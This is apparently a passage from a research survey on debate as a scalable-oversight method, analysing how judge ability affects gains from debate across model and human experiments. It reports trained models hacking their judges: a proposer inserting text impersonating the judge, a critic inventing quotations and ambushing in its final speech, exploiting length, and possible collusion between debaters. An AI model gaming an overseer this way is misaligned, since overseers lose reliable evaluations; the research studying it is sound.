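The stronger judge led by 11 points after consultancy and by less than half a point after debate. Having a critic raised the weaker judge's score by 14 points and the stronger judge's by 3. The complexity theory behind debate would predict this narrowing for two judges above its threshold. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates, by contrast, the best judge stayed ahead at every level of debater strength.

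Part of the weaker judge's gain from debate came from the wording of its instructions. The original prompt told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding, and as a result it seems to have overruled many correct solutions. With a simpler prompt, its score after consultancy rose to 77.4 and its gain from debate fell by half, to 7.3 points. That was still more than the stronger judge's gain of about 2 points.

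It is also unclear why both judges stopped at about 84. Both had the same critic, and if they mostly adopted its opinion, the critic limited both scores. A judge able to catch the critic's mistakes would have scored higher. In the experiment, a judge the same size as the critic did not score higher, but this is little evidence about a judge who knows something the critic doesn't.

### A curve for judging skill

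Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a general formula for how skill at a particular game depends on general capability. In their debate game, the judge tries to identify the correct side and the debaters are its opponents. Let *g* be a model's general capability and *E* its skill at the game, both measured as Elo ratings. Then:

- *E* = *E*₁ if *g* is at or below *g*₁
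- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E* = *E*₂ if *g* is at or above *g*₂

Below *g*₁, a model is too weak to play at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above *g*₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. In between, each extra point of general capability adds α points of skill.

For example, take invented values of 1100 for the floor *g*₁, 1300 for the ceiling *g*₂ and 0.5 for the slope α. A judge rated 1200 then has 50 points more skill than a judge rated 1100 or below, and judges rated 1300 and 1500 both have 100 points more. If a judge on the floor beats certain debaters 50% of the time, the judge rated 1200 beats them 57% of the time and the other two 64%. The sudden threshold that Irving and Askell discussed would appear as a very steep slope, and the modest threshold of the complexity theory would appear as a ceiling that starts at a low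 rating.

To fit the curve, Engels and colleagues had 13 models play both roles. They measured each model's general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Ratings ranged from 1103 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o. The debates used 20 questions from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and the formal logic questions that Kenton's team used.

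On TruthfulQA, judging skill rose with general capability and debating skill stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and the logic questions. On BoolQ, both skills were mostly flat. Engels's team expected debating skill to stay flat because a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent.

The ratings record only whether the judge was right after the debate, so they don't separate the debate's effect from the accuracy the judge would have had without it. A more capable model can answer more TruthfulQA questions correctly without a debate, so its rating would rise even if the debate didn't affect its answers. With only 20 questions, one judge's success rate against one pair of debaters also has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This may be why Engels's team saw no effect of debater strength, while Khan's and Kenton's teams found that stronger debaters make judges more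 accurate.

The team also used the fitted lines to estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the debaters were 400 points more capable than the judge, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart. It also assumes that skill continues along the fitted lines without reaching a ceiling.

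### Judges that learn how the evidence was chosen

The judges in the experiments above had no special training in judging the protocol. The 2026 image experiment mentioned earlier tested how much such training matters. Its judge was a small neural network, and the agents showed it 4 of an image's 36 squares. The experimenters could adjust how well the agents chose, from picking squares at random to picking the best possible ones for their purpose.

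One group of judges was trained only on randomly chosen squares. On images of handwritten digits, the consultant's answer was right 93.5% of the time when the squares were random and 90.4% when the consultant chose them as well as possible. On five other image sets, the consultant's accuracy fell further, by up to 23 points. When two equally strong agents debated, the first agent's answer on the digits was right about 95% of the time.

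The experimenters then trained judges on squares that the agents had chosen strategically. When these judges could also see which digit the agent claimed, accuracy on the digits was 94.4% with consultancy and 93.3% to 94.1% with short debates, so debate no longer had an advantage. The trained judges had learned to believe the agent most of the time, while catching enough of its lies that lying didn't benefit the agent.

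This suggests that an opponent partly makes up for a judge's naivety about how an advocate selects evidence. If so, people with practice in spotting selective evidence would need the opponent less. But the judge in this experiment learned from correct labels, and a developer who had those wouldn't need debate. The agents also made no verbal arguments, so the experiment doesn't test the reasoning that debate is supposed to help with.

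### Debaters trained against a model judge

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems, and a judge who does well on a fixed set of debates may do badly once the debaters have adapted. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to defend assigned answers to reading questions. Their judge became more accurate as the debaters trained, and they found signs that the training made the arguments stronger and more informative. In two experiments from 2026, the model in training instead wrote its own solutions to mathematics problems, and another copy of it learned to criticise them.

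Wells and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as proposer and critic and tried two judges, a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the Qwen model itself. With the weak judge, debate training produced more accurate solutions than training the proposer alone, but less accurate ones than training with an answer key. With the strong judge, which could already classify solutions almost perfectly, the methods performed about the same. As in Kenton's 2024 experiments, debate helped little when the judge already had enough knowledge to evaluate the answers.

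Both judges got worse as training went on. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language, and the judges increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first agree with the proposer and then denounce the solution in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge declined quickly and the strong one gradually, so a stronger judge delayed judge hacking but didn't prevent it. The proposer's solutions kept improving anyway, perhaps because a better solution was still more likely to survive the attack. The results come from a single run of each method, so the differences between methods could be partly luck.

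*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger experiment with harder problems. The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

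When the proposer trained without a critic, its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The proposer had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key.

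The 2-point advantage at the peak is modest, and the researchers say their statistics overstate its certainty because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, its verdicts quickly got worse. A critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, the weakened judge trained a proposer nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge had trained with only a critique. In earlier tests, the reply had not helped the normal judge.

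This seems to conflict with Khan's finding that a weaker judge did worse when debates ran beyond two rounds. One possible explanation is that the judges were weak in different ways. GPT-3.5, the weaker judge in Khan's experiment, was a less capable model, while the weakened Gemini judge still had all its mathematical knowledge but little chance to use it. A reply that points to the line worth checking may help a judge like Gemini, but may just confuse a less capable one further.

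Before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The proposer replied in the same style. The judge's verdicts were still better with this exchange than without it.

The critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, critiques grew longer and longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers set limits of 50 to 150 words and concluded that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players. The limits have a drawback, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Barnes and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their 250-character claims about floating ice.

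A further test suggests that the judge was the bottleneck. The researchers kept the proposer fixed and rewarded the critic according to an answer key. When the critic only had to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When it had to persuade the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to change.

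### What carries over to people

A larger language model tends to know more, reason better and lose track less often than a smaller one, whereas in people these abilities can vary separately. A physics expert may be a careless reader, for example. So if weaker models gain more or less from debate, we can't tell which human weakness the finding applies to. The experiment that limited a judge's reasoning without changing its knowledge is more informative on this point, because it resembles a person judging with too little time.

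Some errors of model judges seem specific to models. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often favoured whichever answer came first or second, and did so more after debates than under other protocols. Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because they preferred text from their own family of models. Asking judges to reason before answering either lowered their accuracy or made no difference. The team guesses that a weak judge's own reasoning distracted it from the debaters' better reasoning. They also suspect that models get little practice at judging arguments because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. If so, results from model judges may understate how much a person could benefit from the same debate.

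In other ways, model judges may make debate look too easy. Each of the five pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used debaters and a judge from the same developer, as did the Gemini experiments on debate training. Related models may find each other's explanations easier to follow than a person would. They may also share blind spots, so that both the critic and the judge miss certain errors. A person judging an AI system wouldn't find the explanations as easy to follow and probably wouldn't have the same blind spots.

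The earlier studies that compared people and models directly had mixed results. People and models gained similar amounts from debate in Khan's study but often disagreed in Rahman's, and in Carro's, people improved while most models did not. These differences are large enough that an accuracy figure or threshold measured on models shouldn't be used as an estimate for people.

The conditions for success are more likely to transfer to human judges than the numbers are. A critic that can't recognise wrong answers any better than the judge can has little to offer any judge, human or model. Before running a debate with people, researchers could test how well the judges and the critic each classify the same answers. They could also observe whether people keep checking once a critic has spoken. The judges that stopped checking in the code experiments behaved somewhat like the people in Jain's study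 who relied too heavily on an AI's verdict when they could see it.

It is harder to say which kinds of judge hacking would transfer to human judges. A person would presumably notice a fake message from the judge in a solution. Confident bluffing, emphatic language and length are more worrying, since slanted rhetoric, including extra length, shifted human verdicts in Liu's experiment. An AI system trained for a long time against human judges might also find weaknesses that no model judge has.

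In some uses, a model would be the actual judge rather than a stand-in for a human. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that model judges spare developers from designing a separate reward for each task, and that it is natural for each generation of models to judge the next one in training. Experiments with model judges would apply fairly directly to such uses, at least on tasks like the ones tested. People would still have to decide whether to trust the judge, and might supply the verdicts it learns from, as they did for the judge that Arnesen's team retrained.

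## Whether abler judges gain more or less

Experiments with model judges of different strengths have produced conflicting results. A larger and a smaller model ended up performing equally well after reading the same debates about programs, but in debates about hidden stories the best judge outperformed the others regardless of how strong the debaters were. There are four arguments about how a judge's ability should affect the gain from help, and each is consistent with some of these results.

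### Abler judges need less help

Debaters help a judge by supplying facts the judge doesn't know and inferences the judge wouldn't make alone. Abler judges know more and infer more, so debaters have less to add. For example, a pharmacist who already knows that warfarin and ibuprofen interact learns nothing from a debater who says so.

The code experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is the best evidence that abler judges gain less from debate, because both judges read the same debates. Debate raised the smaller judge's score by 17 points and the larger judge's by 4, compared with seeing only the proposed solution. In the debate experiments of Carro and colleagues, people with false beliefs also tended to gain more than the others.

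The argument rests on the assumption that weak judges can use help as well as strong ones can. But a judge who doesn't know a fact may also be unable to tell that it is true when one debater states it and the other denies it.

A weak judge can also gain a lot by copying a critic's opinion. Suppose a critic classifies 85% of answers correctly, and two judges who score 55% and 75% alone both copy it. The weaker judge gains 30 points and the stronger gains 10. Copying may be part of the reason why both judges in the code experiment ended at the same level. Copying is harder when two debaters defend opposite answers, because the judge has to decide which one to copy. The hidden-story debates had this form, and the weaker judges there did not catch up.

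### Abler judges make better use of help

When debaters argue for opposite answers, one of them is defending a wrong answer, so the debate helps only judges who can tell which arguments are sound. If abler judges are better at this, they should gain more. A judge with no such skill would do no better than picking a debater at random, however well the honest one argues.

Khan and colleagues tested three model judges and found that with more capable judges, debate recovered more of the gap between the judge's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with the full text, while consultancy recovered less. But these judges all started near 50% accuracy, so any judge that finished ahead had to have gained more.

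People who are better at judging arguments gain more from hearing them, almost by definition. The argument that abler judges gain more also assumes that cleverer or better-informed judges are better at judging arguments, and the evidence for that is mixed. The strongest judge in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues got most of its formal-logic debates wrong through its own errors of logic, and in the code and puzzle pairings a judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict its gain. There is no evidence either way for human judges.

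### The gain is largest at a middling capability gap

Debaters who know no more than the judge have nothing to add. As their lead grows they have more to add, but the judge may be unable to follow them if they are far ahead. Michael and colleagues worried, for example, that debaters might easily make long, complex false arguments that the judge can't tell from legitimate ones. If both points hold, the gain should rise as the capability gap grows, then fall once the gap is too wide.

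Kenton and colleagues' results have roughly this shape on the tasks where they hid nothing from the judge, with only the two judges of middling strength showing a possible gain. The code pairings in which the critic was no better than the judge also support the small-gap side of the curve, because debate added nothing there. The evidence for the large-gap side comes mostly from small models, Gemma 7B in Kenton's experiments and Gemma-3-4B in Carro's, which may simply lose track of a long exchange.

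The argument also assumes that only the size of the gap matters, but the experiments suggest that its cause and kind matter too. An experimenter can widen the gap by strengthening the debaters or by weakening the judge. In Khan's debates, stronger debaters made every judge more accurate, but weaker judges were less accurate with the same debaters. A gap in information also differs from a gap in reasoning. People who had never seen the story lacked all the relevant evidence and still gained 28 points, because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact.

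### Above a low threshold, ability hardly matters

The remaining argument comes from complexity theory, and it has four steps:

1. Any full justification of a false answer contains at least one false step.
2. A competent opponent finds that step and points to it.
3. The step is small enough for a modest judge to check.
4. So every judge who can check steps of that size reaches the right verdict, and extra ability adds nothing.

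Brown-Cohen and colleagues strengthened the case for this in 2026 by asking how few bits (single yes-or-no symbols) of a question and its debate a judge has to read. They proved that for every question debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

The proof starts with an ordinary debate whose judge would have to read the whole transcript and do a long calculation to reach a verdict, and it shifts that work onto the debaters. Alice writes out the calculation, and Bob points to a wrong step in it, as in the protocol for ordinary computations. The judge only has to check that step, a single operation on two bits, so a very limited judge can replace a capable one.

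Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20 bits for a question a million bits long, but the theorem determines the number only up to a constant factor. If the number of steps in the original calculation were the cube of the question's length, their bound would be 63 bits, which is still very small.

No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can look at fewer than 2¹⁹ (about half a million) different places across all possible runs. If the answer depends on all million bits of the question, some of those bits could never affect the judge's verdict. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most a few bits.

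The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes that everyone knows exactly how the judge reaches a verdict, since Alice has to write the procedure out, and nobody can do that for a person deciding whether an essay is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems debaters with limited resources, judges whose workings are opaque, and questions that depend on human values. They also leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

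The evidence from real debates is mixed. A low threshold would explain why the two judges in the code experiment performed equally well, but not why Khan's best judge still outperformed the others. Supporters of the argument can reply that Khan's debaters were far from optimal.

### How much patience the truth needs

Kovařík and Carey built a simpler model in 2019 that shows where the threshold argument can fail. In the model, the world is a list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater reveals the value of one feature per round. The judge can check a feature, so debaters gain nothing by lying about it. After *N* rounds the judge forms a belief, and each debater's reward depends on how close its answer is to that belief compared with the opponent's answer.

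This judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on every feature. Their only limit is that they have the patience for just 2*N* pieces of evidence. Of the five kinds of ability, the model varies only care and time.

If the correct answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate reaches it, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible.

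For example, suppose the question is whether all 20 welds on a bridge are sound, and each weld has an even chance of being sound. In fact they all are. In a debate of ten rounds, the honest debater shows the judge ten sound welds while the opponent talks about irrelevant details such as the paint. Ten welds remain unseen, so the judge puts the chance that all 20 are sound at 1 in 1,024 and sides with the liar. After 19 rounds the judge would put the chance at 50%, and after 20 would be certain that all the welds are sound. The threshold for this question isn't low, and it would be higher for a bridge with 200 welds.

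Kovařík and Carey describe two other kinds of difficult question. If the judge wants to know whether the number of faulty welds is odd or even, each weld could flip the answer, so partial evidence doesn't help until the judge knows about every weld. A dishonest debater can also raise an alarming point that takes several rounds to explain away, and the judge then needs more patience than the number of relevant features suggests.

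Ability matters more gradually on other questions. In a version of the model where each argument only narrows down the value of one feature, and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, the bound on the judge's error falls to an eighth of its starting size after 9 rounds, a sixteenth after 16 and a thirty-second after 25. A more patient judge always does better, but the gains shrink as the debate gets longer.

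The bridge question looks very hard to settle in Kovařík and Carey's model but easy in Brown-Cohen's, where Alice would claim that all 20 welds are sound, Bob would have to name a faulty one, and the judge would look at that weld. The difference is that Brown-Cohen's protocol lets a debater make a general claim that the opponent has to refute. Kovařík and Carey suggest allowing such claims as an improvement. Their judge ignores that debaters choose what to reveal, and so learns nothing from the opponent's silence about faulty welds. A judge who reasoned that the opponent would have shown a faulty weld if there were one would need much less patience.

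The modest ability that the theory requires of judges therefore includes drawing conclusions from an opponent's silence, a skill people may not have by default. Judges faced this problem when they had to notice that nobody ever quoted a line about bounty hunters. The inference is also only as reliable as the opponent, because a weak or colluding opponent may not point out a real fault.

Many questions also can't be settled by finding a single flaw. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that many judgements require combining several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. A debater could offer a method for combining them, such as a probability calculation, but would have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which might be impossible if the judge doesn't understand it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar protocols still have no good way to combine correlated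 evidence. If a claim starts at even odds and three studies each triple the odds, a judge who treats the studies as independent will reach 96%. If all three reused the same data, the right figure is 75%, but the judge could miss this even after checking every quotation from the studies.

### When the judge errs systematically

Reducing a debate to one check keeps a judge's random mistakes from adding up over the thirty or so checks in a debate like the one about primes.

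A dishonest debater can exploit mistakes that the judge makes every time by steering the debate to one of them. If a judge always misjudges 1 step in 10,000, a calculation of a million steps contains about 100 exploitable steps. A judge ten times as reliable would leave about ten, which is just as bad because the debater needs only one. Against an ideal dishonest debater, greater ability helps only when almost no exploitable steps remain, so the ability threshold is very high instead of very low.

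Real debaters don't know a judge's blind spots perfectly, so how much the judge's ability helps depends on how hard those blind spots are to find.

Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with wrong beliefs about how likely each possible world is. In their model, failures arise for an unbiased judge only on especially difficult questions, but they warn that these failures might become normal for a biased one. A made-up debate shows that the kind of bias matters. In each round, the honest debater presents evidence that should triple the odds on the right answer, and the dishonest debater presents independent evidence that should double the odds on the wrong one.

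| Judge | Belief in the right answer at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Starts with a wrong belief | 20% | 65% | 94% |
| Overrates the dishonest side's evidence | 50% | 19% | 5% |

The judge in the last row reacts to the dishonest side's evidence as if it quadrupled the odds. More evidence can correct a wrong starting belief, because that error is fixed, but this judge makes a new error every round, so a longer debate makes the judge worse. The first and last judges differ only moderately in how they weigh one kind of evidence, yet the first ends up almost certain of the truth and the last almost certain of the lie. Small differences in this kind of ability can produce the sharp threshold that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* described, below which debate makes judges worse.

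In 2025, Irving proposed limiting the damage from judges' errors by letting a debater win only with an argument that would survive errors in a fraction ε of the judge's answers. A more reliable judge would allow a smaller ε, so more true answers would have an argument good enough to win. Abler judges would then mainly settle more questions, and experiments that measure only accuracy on settled questions would miss this benefit.

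### How the answer changes with the baseline

If there were a sharp threshold, each of the other three arguments could also seem right, depending on which judges were tested. Suppose debate does nothing for judges whose unaided accuracy is below 60% and brings all others to 90%. Judges with unaided accuracies of 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% would then gain 0, 25, 15 and 5 percentage points. An experimenter who compared the judges at 55% and 65% would conclude that abler judges gain more. Comparing those at 65% and 85% would suggest the opposite, and testing all four would show a peak at 65%. So an experimenter can infer little about the rest of the range from any two judges.

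The choice of baseline can also reverse a result. The figures below come from Khan's main test, where people were the better judges.

| Measure | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from debate over no help | 28 points | 28 points |
| Errors removed, compared with no help | 70% | 54% |
| Share of the gap to reading the full text that debate closed | 70% to 97% | 63% |
| Gain from debate over consultancy | 10 points | 22 points |
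| Errors removed, compared with consultancy | 45% | 48% |

Debate improved people's and the model's accuracy by the same number of points over no help, but it improved the model's much more over consultancy. With consultancy, people scored 78% and the model scored 54%. People had already learned a lot from a lone adviser, so they had less left to gain from adding an opponent.

The gain over consultancy is the relevant measure for a developer who already gives judges a single adviser and is considering adding an opponent, and it was larger for the model than for people. The gain over no help better measures how much judges learn from debate, and by that measure people gained at least as much as the model.

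The comparison with unaided judging is less reliable because people's unaided score comes from a separate set of 24 questions. If people would have scored 50% alone on the 47 questions of the main test, close to the model's 48%, their gain would be 38 points and the tie would disappear. The third row gives a range because Khan and colleagues had only a lower bound of 89%, from the dataset's original readers, for how well people would have done with the full text.

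Other experiments allow similar comparisons between weaker and abler judges.

| Study | Weaker and abler judges | Gain over no help (weaker, abler) | Gain over consultancy (weaker, abler) | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | People with a false or true belief about the topic | 24, 9 points | 10, 12 points | The people with false beliefs in the consultancy group started 17 points higher than those in the debate group |
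| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptics and believers in the consensus on COVID-19 | 7, 7 points | 5, 15 points | The two groups started only 2 to 4 points apart |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Qwen judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters | 17, 4 points | 14, 3 points | Both judges could copy the same critic, and the larger one was the same model as the debaters |
| Khan and colleagues | Three model judges, story hidden | Abler gained more | Abler gained more | All started near 50%, so the better judge had to gain more |
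| Kenton and colleagues | Four model judges, nothing hidden | Only the middle two may have gained | Not reported here by judge | The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters |

In the two human studies, which judges gain more again depends on the baseline. In Carro's study, people with false beliefs gain more, but not when the baseline is consultancy. In Rahman's study, believers gain more only when the baseline is consultancy.

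The Qwen comparison is the only one in which the weaker judge clearly gained more on both baselines. Its debaters were copies of the stronger judge, so they had less to teach that judge than in any other comparison. The experiments in which abler judges gained more hid the story from the judges, which removed any starting advantage abler judges might have had. The design of each experiment therefore favoured its result. A fairer test would use judges who differ in unaided accuracy but are all clearly weaker than the debaters, and would have the debaters defend opposite answers so that the judge can't just copy one critic.

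### Judges abler than any tested

The judges in these experiments were mostly crowdworkers, freelancers, students and AI researchers. A developer with an important question could instead select exceptional judges, train them and have them work in groups. The debaters would also have improved by then, so results from today's judges and debaters may not apply.

Better debaters may help judges somewhat. Khan and colleagues' human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, although accuracy did not closely follow the debaters' ratings.

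Better debaters could also change how much a better judge helps. If honest debaters stopped choosing poor quotations, the judge's own mistakes would cause a larger share of the remaining errors. In Khan's debates those mistakes lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points, so even a perfect judge would add little on such questions. The benefit could be much larger on physics or politics, where the judge may not understand the evidence even after the debater has found it, but nobody has measured that benefit.

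A judge selected for subject knowledge would lose that advantage as models improve, for the reason *Confirmation bias* gives in its reanalysis of Bowman's experiment. Skill at checking an argument might last longer, since it doesn't depend on knowing something the debaters don't.

The evidence on which judges benefit from training is mixed. When Khan and colleagues showed a GPT-4-Turbo judge up to four sample debates with the right verdicts, its accuracy rose by about 6 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse as they added more samples, but training it on several hundred examples did help. Taking a majority vote over several of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts added 4 points in debate but slightly lowered its accuracy in consultancy, so improving the judge helped when an opponent was there to challenge the lies. No comparable experiment has trained people.

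Engels and colleagues' model can describe judges and debaters improving together. In the earlier example, each point of general capability added 0.5 points of skill for a judge, so making judges 200 points more capable raised their success rate from 50% to 64%. If each point added 0.1 points of skill for a debater, debaters would cancel this advantage after improving by 1,000 points. Human judges can't improve indefinitely but debaters might, in which case their gains would eventually exceed the judges' as long as each point added some skill.

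Engels and colleagues found that debaters' skill stayed about flat as their capability rose, which would mean that they never catch up. But the models spanned only 274 Elo points. Over that range, a slope of 0.1 would change the success rate by about 4 percentage points, which is hard to detect with 20 questions from each dataset, so the result can't rule out a slow decline in skill that would matter with much stronger debaters. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters really oppose each other, and warn that advanced ones might cooperate to deceive the judge.

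Even honest opposition may become less useful. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, so judges who have practised on human errors, or on the rhetoric of current models, may look for the wrong things. They also expect AI outputs to share errors because models share weights and training data. Two debaters that are copies of one model could miss the same flaw, and then even an excellent judge would not hear about it from either.

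A developer can check such judges without an answer key by reversing the order of the arguments and treating a large change in the outcome as a warning. Kovařík and Carey, who suggest this check, show that when optimal debaters do better by speaking last, the size of the advantage limits how accurate the debate can be. The people in the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues would probably have triggered this warning, although there the first speaker seemed to benefit. A small change is less informative, because in Kovařík and Carey's model with independent evidence the order makes no difference, and a judge with a wrong starting belief can give the same wrong verdict both times.
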